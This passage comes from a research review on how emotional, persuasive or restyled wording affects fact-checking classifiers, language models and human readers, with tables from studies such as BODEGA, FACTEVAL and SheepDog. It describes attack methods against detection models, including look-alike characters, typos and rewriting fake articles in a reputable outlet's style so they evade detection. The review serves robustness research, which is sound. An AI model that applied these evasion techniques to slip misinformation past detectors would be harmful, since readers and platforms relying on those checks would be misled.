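People also compared a sample of successful rewrites from the Wikipedia task with the originals, and judged that only 47% preserved the meaning. The published *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* lists 318 pairs with the same meaning, 246 with different meanings, and 116 in which the rewrite made no sense. The judges sometimes disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Automatic scores and human judgments could also conflict. One team replaced letters with look-alike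 characters and came last in the automatic ranking, yet people rated its rewrites highly for preserving meaning.

Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, moved from fine-tuned classifiers to general-purpose models. They made 16 kinds of small change to FEVER claims, such as typos, synonyms, repeated words and numbers written out as words, without changing the evidence. The changes did not depend on the model under test, so this was closer to a blind attack than an oracle one. They tested a fine-tuned BERT and three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the latter with and without worked examples. All were vulnerable to small changes.

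Mamta and Cocarascu also grouped the claims by sentiment to see whether the models handled positive, negative and neutral claims equally well. This can reveal uneven performance but not the effect of wording, since the groups contain different claims.

Leite and colleagues also tested typos, synonyms and neutral paraphrases as a comparison for their persuasion test. The table shows the accuracy of their RoBERTa classifiers, first with the claim alone and then with the correct evidence. For typos and synonyms, a program altered about 10% of the words at random. For the neutral paraphrase, a language model reworded the claim while keeping its meaning and tone.

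| Version of the claim | FEVER, claim alone | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim alone | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 94.3% | 64.1% | 89.4% |
| Typos | 76.7% | 86.9% | 63.8% | 87.7% |
| Synonyms | 75.5% | 84.5% | 62.9% | 85.7% |
| Translation into German and back | 79.7% | 92.2% | 63.9% | 88.5% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 75.7% | 91.2% | 62.9% | 88.2% |

These losses are modest compared with BODEGA's, probably in large part because nobody searched for the most damaging change to each claim. When the classifier was given evidence, synonyms reduced its performance roughly three times as much as paraphrases did on both collections. Some of that loss may come from the classifier's sensitivity to wording, but a program that picks synonyms from a dictionary can also change a claim's meaning, as the 34% validity rate in the earlier synonym test suggests.

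Typos also reduced the share of relevant evidence that the keyword search method BM25 returned in its top five results, by 10.6 percentage points on FEVER and 2.4 points on FEVEROUS. FEVEROUS claims are about three times as long as FEVER claims, so a misspelled word leaves more correctly spelled words to match.

More recent work extends these tests to language models that search the web for evidence. In *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, the attacker controls only the claim.

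### When a rewrite changes more than the wording

One BODEGA rewrite changed the year in a claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film to 1987. The edit alters one of the sentence's 48 characters, so the character similarity is 0.98, but it makes the true claim false. A classifier that accepts the original and rejects the rewrite is right both times, yet an automatic score would count the changed verdict as a successful attack.

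Filtering by similarity can also remove valid rewrites, since a slogan may share few words with the original claim and still be false for the same reason. Leite and colleagues therefore didn't filter their rewrites by similarity. They had an annotator judge a sample of rewrites against the evidence without seeing the original claims, so that the annotator could not repeat the old label. They dropped 8 of the 23 persuasion techniques because too many of the rewrites no longer fit the original label.

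A rewrite can also become so vague that the original label no longer applies. "The flu vaccine contains a tracking microchip" is false, but "The flu vaccine contains things most people wouldn't expect" is arguably true. A classifier that passes the second sentence has made no mistake about the microchip, because the sentence doesn't mention one. Vagueness is still a problem for fact-checking, since people spread false ideas by hinting at them, but it needs its own label, such as "not enough information".

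Excluding such cases can change a result considerably. Suppose a check of the 90 rewrites from the worked example finds that 10 are no longer clearly false, including 6 of the 18 that passed. The evasion rate then falls from 20% to 15% (12 out of 80). Researchers should check the rewrites that passed separately, because if faulty rewrites are more likely to pass, a random sample of all the rewrites will underestimate their share among those that passed.

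Rewriting whole articles is riskier than rewriting single claims because an article contains more facts that the rewrite could change. Tahmasebi and colleagues had one expert compare 30 rewritten articles with the originals, and most failures came from quotations that changed when the rewriting model made an article negative. Changing the words of a quotation introduces a falsehood even if the rest of the article stays the same.

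When a language model adds loaded wording to a text, it may also introduce other patterns of phrasing, and a classifier trained on human-written text may react to those patterns. Leite and colleagues repeated part of their test with a second rewriting model and got nearly the same accuracy, so the quirks of one model are unlikely to have caused the result. However, two language models may well share patterns that human writing lacks.

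The best protection is a neutral-paraphrase control, in which the same model rewrites every item without changing its tone. In the table above, neutral paraphrasing lowered RoBERTa's score on FEVER by 5.7 points when the classifier received only the claim. If a loaded rewrite of the same claims had lowered the score by 10 points, only about 4 of those points could be attributed to the loaded wording. Without the control, a researcher would attribute all 10 to tone. Tahmasebi and colleagues compare their altered articles with untouched originals and have no rewrite that keeps the original tone, so part of any drop may come from the rewriting itself.

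The control also picks up instability unrelated to style, since some general-purpose models can give different answers to the same question. If such a model judges identical text twice and changes its verdict on 5% of the items it first got right, a test would show an attack success rate of about 5% without any rewriting. The formula counts only items that were correct at first, so it includes random changes from right to wrong but leaves out those from wrong to right.

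### Testing people and machines together

A fair comparison of people and classifiers would give both the same true and false items, each in three versions: the original, a neutral paraphrase, and an emotional or persuasive rewrite. The people who check that the true and false labels still apply after rewording should not be the ones whose beliefs the study measures.

A reader who sees both the flat and loaded microchip claims will probably guess the purpose of the study, so each person should see only one version of each claim. A classifier can judge both versions separately with no memory of the first, so researchers can calculate evasion item by item for a classifier but not for an individual reader. For both, they can compare the share of false items accepted before and after rewriting. In the worked example, the classifier's share rises from 10% to 28%, and researchers could compare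 this increase of 18 percentage points with the change for people. If participants give ratings, truth discernment and the AUC would allow the same kind of comparison.

The choice of rewrites matters even more. If researchers test 15 versions on a classifier and then show people the one that fooled it, they have selected the wording for the classifier's weaknesses, and people will probably look more robust than they are. Researchers should choose the rewrites in advance or search for the worst version separately for each group. Classifiers and people can have quite different weaknesses. Thorne and colleagues' comparison of attacks describes earlier work in which altered characters, as in typos, caused text-processing systems to make errors but barely reduced crowdworkers' accuracy.

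Models and human participants should also have comparable knowledge. A model's general training data may include an old FEVER claim or the Wikipedia page behind it, while a participant may never have heard of the film the claim is about. Using claims too recent for either to know, or giving both the same evidence, would reduce the model's advantage. Web search should be available to both groups or to neither.

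Finally, researchers need to decide whether to compare a classifier with individual readers or with a crowd. Averaging the ratings of 50 people cancels many individual mistakes, so the average can be accurate and stable even when most of the 50 are not. If the question is whether a classifier would do better than someone reading alone, the right comparison is with individual readers.

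## Experiments on human readers

Psychologists first studied the emotions of readers, and their early results suggested that emotion makes people gullible. Newer experiments instead change the wording of a claim, and their results mostly suggest the opposite.

### Emotional readers

*Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (Martel, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) compares two explanations of why people believe false news. The first is that people reason to defend what their political side already thinks, so careful thinkers should be especially good at convincing themselves of falsehoods that suit their side. The second is that people believe false news when they rely on gut feeling, so careful thinking should protect them.

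In the first study, a survey, 409 people reported how strongly they were feeling each of 20 emotions, then rated the accuracy of 20 headlines, half of them false, on a four-point scale. For 16 of the emotions, people who felt the emotion more strongly were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The four exceptions were "interested", "alert", "determined" and "attentive", which sound more like concentration than emotion. People with the weakest negative feelings rated false headlines an estimated 0.50 points above the bottom of the scale, compared with 1.45 points for people with the strongest. Belief in true headlines hardly changed.

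A survey can't show that the feelings caused the belief, so Martel and colleagues also ran four experiments with 3,884 people in total. They told one group to judge headlines by emotion and another by reason. Three experiments also had a control group that got neither instruction. On a six-point scale, false headlines scored 1.32 points above the minimum in the emotion group and 1.20 in the control group. Martel and colleagues correctly describe this as a 10% increase in belief, but the difference is only 0.12 points. Belief in true headlines did not change reliably. Telling people to use reason had no effect compared with the control group, perhaps because most people in the control group said they were already relying on reason.

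The evidence that emotion reduced discernment was weaker than the evidence that it raised belief in false headlines. The overall test of discernment across the three groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.069). The fourth experiment, which used a different panel of 1,175 people, found no effect, though its participants also followed the instructions less closely. The instruction to "rely on emotion" was also blunt enough that some people may have guessed what the researchers expected.

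All three groups read the same headlines, so these experiments say nothing about whether the word "disgusting" helps or hurts the microchip claim.

The survey result also did not replicate in Austria. Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, asked 422 people about their mood and then showed them 12 true and 12 false news items about COVID-19. Mood was not reliably linked to discernment. The surveys differ in ways that might matter. Martel and colleagues asked about feelings "at this moment" and used American political news, while the Austrian survey asked about the past few days.

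Lühring and colleagues also asked how each item made people feel, and false items made people angrier than true ones. Participants also typed their first thought about each item, and the typical words after false news included "bullshit", "nonsense" and "fake". Many of them were angry because they had recognised the item as false. People who were very good or very bad at telling true from false reported more anger at false items than people in the middle. Those who held more misconceptions about COVID-19 got angrier at the true items.

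The pattern for anxiety was simpler. People who found a false headline more frightening also rated it as more accurate. Here too, belief may cause the feeling, because a claim about vaccine injuries is only frightening to someone who thinks it might be true. Participants rated each item's accuracy before they reported their emotions, which makes this explanation more plausible. The sample was educated and left-leaning, and only 4.5% were unvaccinated, so a different group of Austrians might well have felt the other kind of anger.

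### The same claim in two tones

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, two of the three researchers behind the 2020 paper, later worked with Phillips and colleagues on the experiments that changed the wording itself. They had planned to study whether emotional wording makes a false claim harder to correct, but changed the paper's focus after unexpectedly finding that such wording made the claim less believable to begin with.

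There were three experiments, with 2,516 people in total. In the first, 1,005 people each rated three false claims, all in high-emotion wording or all in low-emotion wording, and half of them saw a fact-check beforehand. Without a fact-check, belief in the emotional versions was lower by 0.33 points on a five-point scale. In the second, 1,002 people each rated four false claims, two in each tone, and the difference was 0.36 points. With a fact-check, belief was low whatever the tone. The fact-check therefore achieved less for the emotional versions, but mainly because readers already doubted them. (Some of this may also be a floor effect, since a rating near the bottom of the scale can't fall much further.)

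The third experiment included true headlines. It reused data from 509 people who had each rated 32 headlines on a six-point scale. Half the headlines were true and half false, and half were in each tone. Emotional wording lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.14, a ratio of 2.5. People rated true headlines 1.79 points above false ones in low-emotion wording and about 2.00 points above them in high-emotion wording, so discernment improved by roughly 12%.

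Readers may have believed the emotional version less because it upset them and made them wary, or because they took the style as a sign of an unreliable source. The second experiment partly tests these explanations. In a pretest, the emotional version had made people feel clearly worse in five of the experiment's ten pairs of claims, but not in the other five. The drop in belief was about two-thirds smaller in the pairs that did make people feel worse. This favours the second explanation, since readers doubted emotional wording even when it barely changed how they felt. However, the paper's discussion section describes the opposite pattern, and the reported coefficient matches only the results section.

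The effect also varied a lot from claim to claim. Across 45 claims, emotional wording lowered belief by 0.22 points on average, with an estimated standard deviation between claims of 0.27. If the effects follow a bell curve, emotional wording would raise belief in about one claim in five. Phillips and colleagues could not identify which claims these are, because they would need many more claims to separate the effects of topic, blame and other features. The experiments therefore support a conclusion only about the average effect of emotional headlines. They don't rule out that a skilled propagandist could succeed by trying many versions and keeping the best. They also didn't test positive emotion.

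As the earlier example of 950 true and 50 false items showed, extra scepticism does more harm than good when nearly everything a person reads is true. By the estimates above, emotional wording moves the reader 0.35 points in the right direction for each false item and 0.14 points in the wrong direction for each true item. These effects balance when false items make up 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.35), or about 29%, of the emotional items a person reads. Below that share, emotional wording makes beliefs less accurate overall.

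False items are more likely to be emotional, which makes scepticism towards emotional wording more useful. If 60% of false items and 20% of true ones use loaded wording, as in the earlier worked example, the break-even point drops to about 12% false items in everything the person reads. The actual share is probably far lower. Martel and colleagues cite an estimate that fake news makes up less than 0.5% of Americans' daily media consumption. Some readers see much more, and the scepticism would help a person whose feed is mostly conspiracy pages.

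### Seven persuasion techniques

If readers treat strongly emotional wording as a warning sign, they might treat other rhetorical tricks the same way. Bruns and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland in the spring of 2024. They took common climate myths and their rebuttals from the website Skeptical Science and wrote a plain version of each, plus versions that each used one of seven rhetorical techniques. Each participant read four true and four false statements. Three of the eight were plain and five used a technique.

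After each statement, Bruns and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with the underlying claim, stated without the loaded wording, on a six-point scale. One false claim was that global warming is good for most people on Earth. This is useful because a reader in the headline experiments who gave "the flu vaccine contains a sinister tracking microchip" a low rating may partly have been rejecting the word "sinister".

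The table shows how many points each technique moved agreement compared with the plain versions. The gap in agreement between true and false claims was 1.27 points for plain statements, and the last column shows how much each technique changed it.

| Technique | Sample wording | True claims | False claims | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | "Renowned climate scientists are confident in their assessment that…" | −0.065 | +0.172 | −0.237 |
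| False dilemma | "There is no middle ground." | −0.114 | +0.091 | −0.205 |
| Name-calling | "Only wannabe-experts disregard that…" | −0.350 | −0.174 | −0.176 |
| Appeal to popularity | "The overwhelming majority of people and scientists agrees that…" | −0.073 | +0.013 | −0.086 |
| Casting doubt | "Doubt people who claim/deny that…" | −0.107 | −0.051 | −0.056 |
| Conversation killer | "It's that simple." | −0.246 | −0.192 | −0.054 |
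| Loaded language | "Do not be misguided: …" | −0.111 | −0.105 | −0.006 |

None of the seven techniques made people better at telling true claims from false ones. Three of them (authority, false dilemma and name-calling) made people reliably worse at it, and the changes from the other four were small enough to be due to chance. Only appeals to authority and false dilemmas raised agreement with false claims. Insults and conversation killers lowered agreement with both true and false claims. The effects were small. Averaged over all seven techniques, agreement fell by about 0.10 points, while the difference in agreement between true and false claims was more than ten times as large.

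The result for authority makes sense because "Climate scientists confirm that" is a factual claim as well as a rhetorical device. When the phrase introduces a false claim, it adds a second falsehood, which gives readers who trust scientists a decent reason to move towards agreement. It adds little to a true claim, because most Europeans already knew that climate scientists supported it. This technique therefore doesn't fit neatly into the idea of persuasion "apart from the facts", and the readers who fell for it were not being especially irrational.

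Phillips and colleagues found that emotional wording lowered belief in false headlines much more than in true ones, while Bruns and colleagues found that loaded language lowered belief in true and false claims equally. The difference may come from the wording, since loaded phrases like "It is foolish to…" are used to scold the reader, while emotional headlines are meant to make the reader angry at somebody else. People may also have firmer views about the climate, the topic Bruns and colleagues tested, than about a random news headline, so tone may affect those views less. With only one experiment behind each result, it is hard to choose between these explanations.

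The persuasive statements averaged 65 words and the plain ones 42, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of wording from that of length. The extra length could have made the persuasive versions more convincing, because readers sometimes take a longer text as a sign that there are more arguments, or less convincing, because readers also lose patience. Participants found the persuasive versions harder to understand. Bruns and colleagues found that the results held after adjusting for this, but they report no adjustment for length.

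The small average fall of 0.10 points could easily be a length effect. Length is a less likely explanation for the differences between techniques, because extra words alone should not raise agreement with false claims in one version and lower it in another, unless the versions also differed greatly in length. It is also unlikely to explain the narrower gap between true and false statements, which were about equally long. A plain version padded to 65 words would have shown whether length was responsible. Machine tests need a neutral paraphrase for the same reason.

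Some of the labels are also debatable. The experiment counts "We can reduce greenhouse gas emissions sufficiently without significant impact on our economy" as true and its opposite as false, although both depend on what "sufficiently" and "significant" mean. Bruns and colleagues describe their measure as agreement, not as an ability to recognise facts.

### Failing to spot a bad argument

The experiments described so far tested whether people believe a claim. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice that an argument doesn't support its conclusion, and found that emotional wording made them somewhat worse at it. They took 200 short fallacious arguments from a collection of teaching examples, 40 for each of five fallacies. One typical argument is that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep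 them. Four language models then produced 800 emotional versions, using loaded words, an added image or an added anecdote.

Groups of three crowdworkers read the arguments, picked the fallacy from a list (or "none"), and rated how convincing each argument was from 1 to 5. They were worse at naming the fallacy in the emotional versions, where their macro F1 score averaged about 0.48, compared with 0.563 on the originals, a relative drop of 14.5%. They still marked most of the emotional versions as fallacious, though the share fell from about 91% to 86%.

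Meanwhile, the arguments became only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing, and their average rating was low, at 1.67 out of 5. So readers can get worse at diagnosing an argument without being persuaded by it. One reason may be that they often don't want to believe the conclusion of a textbook fallacy, or already believe it regardless of the argument.

Loaded words caused the largest losses with three of the four rewriting models, although anecdotes caused losses about as large on average. This is a little surprising because loaded words add the least text. Chen and colleagues found that versions with more added words tended to show smaller losses. They suggest that an extra sentence leaves the original fallacy intact and easy to find, whereas loaded words are spread throughout it.

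Readers also reported which emotion they felt most strongly. Those who reported fear scored 0.283 on naming fallacies and those who reported sadness 0.337, against 0.437 for those who felt nothing in particular and 0.528 for those who reported enjoyment. The experiment did not assign emotions at random, the three readers of each argument agreed on the emotion little more than they would have by chance, and only about half of the labels named any emotion. The scores are therefore only a hint that fear goes with less clear thinking, in line with the Austrian result on anxiety.

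The 14.5% figure probably overstates the effect of tone somewhat. In a preliminary check, the models kept the original faulty reasoning in 89% of rewrites. Chen and colleagues then dropped the weaker models and the rewriting style that most often broke the logic, so the final share should be higher, but if a rewrite changed the fallacy, a reader who identified it correctly would be marked wrong. They had no neutral rewrite as a control. The collection also contained no sound arguments, so a reader who called everything fallacious would have done very well on the simpler question, and the experiment can't show whether emotional wording makes it harder to tell good arguments from bad ones.

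### Doubt that wears off

Everyone in these experiments answered immediately. A reader may dismiss a claim because of the word "Shocking!" and a month later remember the claim but not why they dismissed it. Psychologists call this kind of delayed rise in persuasion a sleeper effect. In *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2016) explain that researchers proposed the idea for messages from sources that lack credibility. The effect has long been difficult to reproduce.

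*The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Communication Research*) reports five experiments on sensational headlines, which Petrova (2025) describes in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*. In one, 503 people rated health headlines such as "Smoking may bring lower back pain," with or without an opening word like "Shocking!" The sensational opening lowered belief. When the same people rated the headlines again 54 days later, all in plain wording, their belief in the ones that had carried the opening had gone up.

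The same thing happened after two weeks with a different set of headlines, and when people had read a short article under the headline. It also extended to related statements on the same topic that the headline had not mentioned. Across the five experiments, both the initial drop and the later recovery were medium-sized.

The usual explanation is that people remember the message and forget the reason to distrust it. But in one experiment, Zhou and colleagues reminded some participants of the original headline, including its sensational opening, and their belief still recovered. If forgetting were the only cause, the reminder should have brought back their doubt. The claim may have become familiar, or the sensational word may have made it more memorable. The researchers leave this open.

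Petrova reports that the initial suppression of belief disappeared, not that sensational headlines ended up more believable than plain ones. All the headlines were true, because the researchers did not want to leave people with false beliefs. The recovery was therefore a good thing for these claims, as people had started out too sceptical. Belief in false claims may recover in the same way, but people can pick up reasons to reject them in the intervening weeks, for example from a fact-check. The participants were Chinese and the headlines were about health, so the results might differ for other audiences or topics.

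### Belief and sharing

Emotional wording can make a post less believable and still help it spread. Phillips and colleagues found both patterns on X (formerly Twitter) using Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write short notes adding context to other people's posts and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They collected 58,358 rated notes on 33,591 posts from January 2021 to April 2023 and used a language model to estimate how much positive and negative sentiment each text contained.

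Notes with more emotional language got worse ratings. As negative sentiment in a note rose from about 7% to 60%, the estimated chance that a rater called it helpful fell from 63% to 49%. As positive sentiment rose over a much narrower range, the estimated chance fell from 58% to 54%. This pattern agrees with the experiments but is weaker evidence, because an angry note may also be badly sourced, and rating a note helpful is different from judging it true.

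Phillips and colleagues found that the posts themselves got more retweets and likes when their sentiment was more negative. As negative sentiment rose from about 2% to 87%, the expected number of retweets rose from 2,281 to 3,047 and the number of likes from 12,185 to 14,057, after adjusting for factors such as the author's follower count. The posts were not matched for topic, so some of the rise may come from subjects like wars and scandals, which are both upsetting and widely shared. All of the posts had also attracted a note, so they are not a typical sample of what people post.

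People may share something they don't believe, or haven't thought about, to mock it, warn friends about it, or show which side they are on. Retweeting also takes only a second, and nobody asks users to rate the post's accuracy first. Participants in the experiments were asked to rate accuracy, and Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why they noticed the tone and discounted it. A person scrolling through a feed may not do the same.

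Studies of teenagers show a similar split, though they are small or hard to compare. In *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents*, credibility ratings depended on whether an item was true, while the wish to share it was strongest among those who reacted with fear or anger. In *Good news or bad news?*, high-school students were more willing to share false headlines with a positive tone. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the first study measured readers' reactions and the second measured the headlines' content. The second study's follow-up experiment had only 40 participants, all regular sharers.

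On average, emotional wording doesn't seem to fool people, though training that teaches them to spot emotional manipulation assumes it does. Phillips and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pennycook and others in which such training improved discernment only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy. If people are fooled because they don't stop to judge accuracy, the reminder may account for much of the improvement.

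Emotional wording lowers belief but increases sharing, so its total effect on how many people hold a false belief depends on the size of each change. If an emotional version of a false post reaches 34% more readers, in line with the rise in retweets on X, it will produce more believers than the plain version unless the share of readers who believe it falls by more than a quarter. In the three headline experiments, average belief ratings fell by 4% to 10%. This comparison is rough, because a fall in average ratings doesn't translate directly into a fall in the number of believers, and the retweet figure is a correlation. But it suggests that emotional wording could spread a false belief further even though readers trust the post less, and the effect would be larger if their doubt fades within a few weeks.

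## Tests that change the tone of news articles

A news article can carry more tone than a single claim, because its headline, narration and choice of quotations can all be loaded. Researchers who test classifiers on rewritten articles mostly use the same three collections. PolitiFact, named after the fact-checking site, has 450 political articles, and GossipCop has 7,916 celebrity stories. LUN, short for Labeled Unreliable News, has 7,500 mostly political articles, and its fake half mixes satire, hoaxes and propaganda. In each collection, half the articles are labeled "real" and half "fake". The usual test sets contain a fifth of each collection, which is 90 articles for PolitiFact, 1,584 for GossipCop and 1,500 for LUN.

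On balanced test sets like these, random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 50 out of 100, and giving every article the same label gives about 33.

### Borrowing another publisher's style

Most of the later work builds on *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023). The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake test articles in the style of CNN or The New York Times, and real ones in the style of a tabloid, either the National Enquirer or The Sun. All 13 existing classifiers they tested had lower F1 scores on the rewritten articles in all three collections. The table shows results for some of these classifiers before and after the rewriting, using the CNN and National Enquirer styles. The last row is SheepDog, the classifier that Wu and colleagues built in response.

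| Classifier | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| BERT with added emotion features | 87.8 → 72.4 | 75.4 → 69.5 | 81.5 → 56.6 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B, zero-shot | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
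| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

The second row shows that adding emotion features to BERT raised its score by 2.8 points on the original PolitiFact articles but by almost nothing on the rewritten ones.

LLaMA2's score of 25.8 is lower than it would have got by labeling every article fake, so it got most labels wrong. This can happen because Wu and colleagues reversed the usual styles of real and fake articles. A classifier that has learned to treat tabloid style as a sign of fake news will reject the real articles and accept the fake ones.

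Fake news writers have an obvious reason to imitate CNN, but hardly anybody would want to make a true report sound like the National Enquirer. Yet much of the measured drop in scores came from restyling the true reports. On LUN, RoBERTa scored 52.5 or 53.6 when the real articles imitated the National Enquirer and 68.3 or 69.5 when they imitated The Sun, depending on whether the fakes imitated CNN or The New York Times. At least 16 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost therefore depended on how lurid the real articles became, so not all of the drop shows disguised fakes evading detection.

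These results do not isolate the effect of tone, because a publisher's style includes more than emotion. An article written in CNN's style may also have a different structure and more careful attribution.

### How SheepDog learns to ignore style

SheepDog starts from RoBERTa and changes the training. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes a sober version ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and a lurid one ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). Both keep the label of the original. Training then minimises the sum of three penalties:

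total = error on the original + disagreement between versions + error on the reasons

The first penalty is the ordinary one for a wrong or uncertain verdict. The second compares the classifier's verdict on the original with its verdicts on the two rewrites, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. If the classifier gives the original a 90% chance of being fake and the sober version a 40% chance, the divergence is about 0.55. For the third, GPT-3.5 lists the problems with each fake training article, choosing from four options such as a lack of credible sources, and RoBERTa has to predict the list.

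In the one-feature classifier described earlier, training increased the weight on loaded language because that reduced the penalty. Here the same article appears in both tones with the same label, so relying on tone increases the penalty.

Nearly all the benefit came from the rewrites. When Wu and colleagues removed them, SheepDog's score on the restyled LUN articles fell from 85.6 to 53.3, about the same as plain RoBERTa's. Removing the list of problems lowered the score by less than one point on every collection. SheepDog still lost seven points on PolitiFact when the articles were restyled, so the training reduced its dependence on style but did not eliminate it.

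It also beat RoBERTa by 11 points on the untouched LUN articles. Wu and colleagues explain that LUN's test articles come from publishers that do not appear in the training data, so a classifier that has memorised house styles does badly even when nobody is attacking it. (They also say that they split LUN at random, which is hard to square with this.)

### Positive, negative and neutral versions

Tahmasebi and colleagues tested rewrites that change an article's sentiment without reference to a publisher. They expected real news to be more positive than fake news, so in their first test a language model made the real articles negative and the fake ones positive, again reversing the expected pattern. The table shows macro F1 before and after the rewrites.

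| Classifier | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.3 → 59.8 | 74.1 → 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 → 78.4 | 77.1 → 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 72.7 → 67.7 | 54.4 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, zero-shot | 58.4 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 41.4 |

The zero-shot models' performance dropped the least, but it was lower to begin with. On GossipCop, Llama dropped from slightly above chance to chance level. SheepDog's performance dropped about half as much as RoBERTa's on PolitiFact, so some of the benefit of its training against restyled news carried over to changes in sentiment.

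Tahmasebi and colleagues then ran Llama, the steadiest model, on positive, negative and neutral versions of every article and counted each way a verdict could change. The next table gives the evasions and sabotages, along with the total number of articles that Llama called real, which is calculated by adding up the counts.

| Version | PolitiFact: called real | PolitiFact: caught fakes that pass | PolitiFact: accepted real articles rejected | GossipCop: called real | GossipCop: caught fakes that pass | GossipCop: accepted real articles rejected |
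|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 of 90 | – | – | 73% | – | – |
| Neutral | 69 of 90 | 10 of 22 | 5 of 45 | 77% | 128 of 267 | 81 of 633 |
| Positive | 52 of 89 | 4 of 22 | 12 of 44 | 47% | 26 of 267 | 260 of 633 |
| Negative | 47 of 90 | 2 of 22 | 13 of 45 | 41% | 34 of 267 | 299 of 633 |

(The published counts for the positive version of PolitiFact leave out one article.)

Rewriting in a neutral tone made almost half of the previously detected fake articles pass as real in both collections, while a positive or negative tone did so for 9% to 18%. Tahmasebi and colleagues dropped their first hypothesis and concluded that neutral articles are more likely to be classified as real, and emotional ones, whether positive or negative, as fake. They suggest this is because legitimate news agencies aim for a neutral tone.

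The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Llama labeled 68 of the original PolitiFact articles real and 69 of the neutral versions, so neutral wording made almost no difference. Emotional wording in either direction reduced the number a lot. Llama seems to treat emotion as a sign that an article is fake, and to treat neutral text much like ordinary news.

Neutral wording helped fake articles pass as real but did not help real articles. On GossipCop, the number of fakes that Llama called real rose from 525 to 591, while the number of real articles it called real went from 633 to 630. This would be expected if the fakes had more emotional wording to lose. The number of missed fakes rose by only 66, despite 128 evasions, because neutral wording also led Llama to catch 62 fakes that it had missed before. The evasion rate does not count those 62.

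Some of those changes in both directions are probably noise. Llama classified only 57% of the original GossipCop articles correctly, so many of the 267 fakes it first detected must have been lucky guesses, and almost any rewording would make it miss some of them.

### Does neutral wording read as real?

The claim that classifiers label neutral articles as real rests mainly on results from Llama. Tahmasebi and colleagues also tested other classifiers on the neutral versions, with mixed results.

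| Classifier | PolitiFact: real accepted | PolitiFact: fakes caught | GossipCop: real accepted | GossipCop: fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 89% | 36% | 80% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, zero-shot | 96% | 22% | 99% | 4% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 100% | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| SheepDog | 69% | 98% | 7% | 96% |

(The published row for DeBERTa, a relative of RoBERTa, can't be right for PolitiFact, since it gives perfect precision on both labels and an accuracy of 70%. The 100% here is the value that fits the published accuracy and F1.)

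Both zero-shot models fit the claim, but DeBERTa does so only on PolitiFact and shows the opposite pattern on GossipCop. Qwen classified nearly every neutral GossipCop story as real. However, its F1 of 46.8 on the original stories was already below chance, so it was probably heavily biased towards one answer before the tone changed.

SheepDog's results contradict the claim on both collections. On the original PolitiFact articles, it correctly classified 91% of the real ones and 88% of the fake ones. After neutralisation, it correctly classified 69% of the real ones and 98% of the fake ones, so neutral wording made it more likely to label articles fake. On GossipCop, it labelled almost everything fake and had an F1 of 39.6.

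Tahmasebi and colleagues illustrate their finding with a fake story about a White House chef who resigned because the president only ate fast food. SheepDog flagged the original but not the neutral version. That example is unusual, since by their figures SheepDog missed only one of the 45 neutral fake stories in PolitiFact.

A later test of zero-shot models is also evidence against the idea that neutral text is the hardest. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) ran three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) on the rewrites that Wu and colleagues had made for training SheepDog. Each article has two sober versions and two lurid ones. The lurid versions reduced accuracy much more than the sober ones in all nine combinations of model and collection. They cut it to between 58% and 83% of its original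 level, so a model that got 80% of the originals right would fall to between 46% and 66%. The sober versions had little effect, and on GossipCop they raised accuracy slightly.

Singh and colleagues mainly studied confidence, measuring the average gap between how sure a model was and how often it was right. Sober rewriting changed that gap by between −0.03 and +0.10, while lurid rewriting widened it by 0.22 to 0.40. The models were still very sure while getting far more articles wrong, so a platform that sends only doubtful cases to human reviewers could miss these errors.

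In both studies, small zero-shot models tended to classify emotional text as fake. The studies differ on how much neutral wording harms detection, possibly for several reasons. They used different rewriting models, and "sensational" is probably a stronger instruction than "negative". Singh and colleagues also report overall accuracy for these rewrites, which can hide an increase in fakes accepted as real if the model also accepts more real articles. They warn that GPT-3.5's sensational rewrites may be unusually alike, and that such odd text might make a model worse at any task, not just at detecting fakes. They could test this by asking the models to name the topic of the same rewrites, but they have not done so.

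### Traces of machine rewriting

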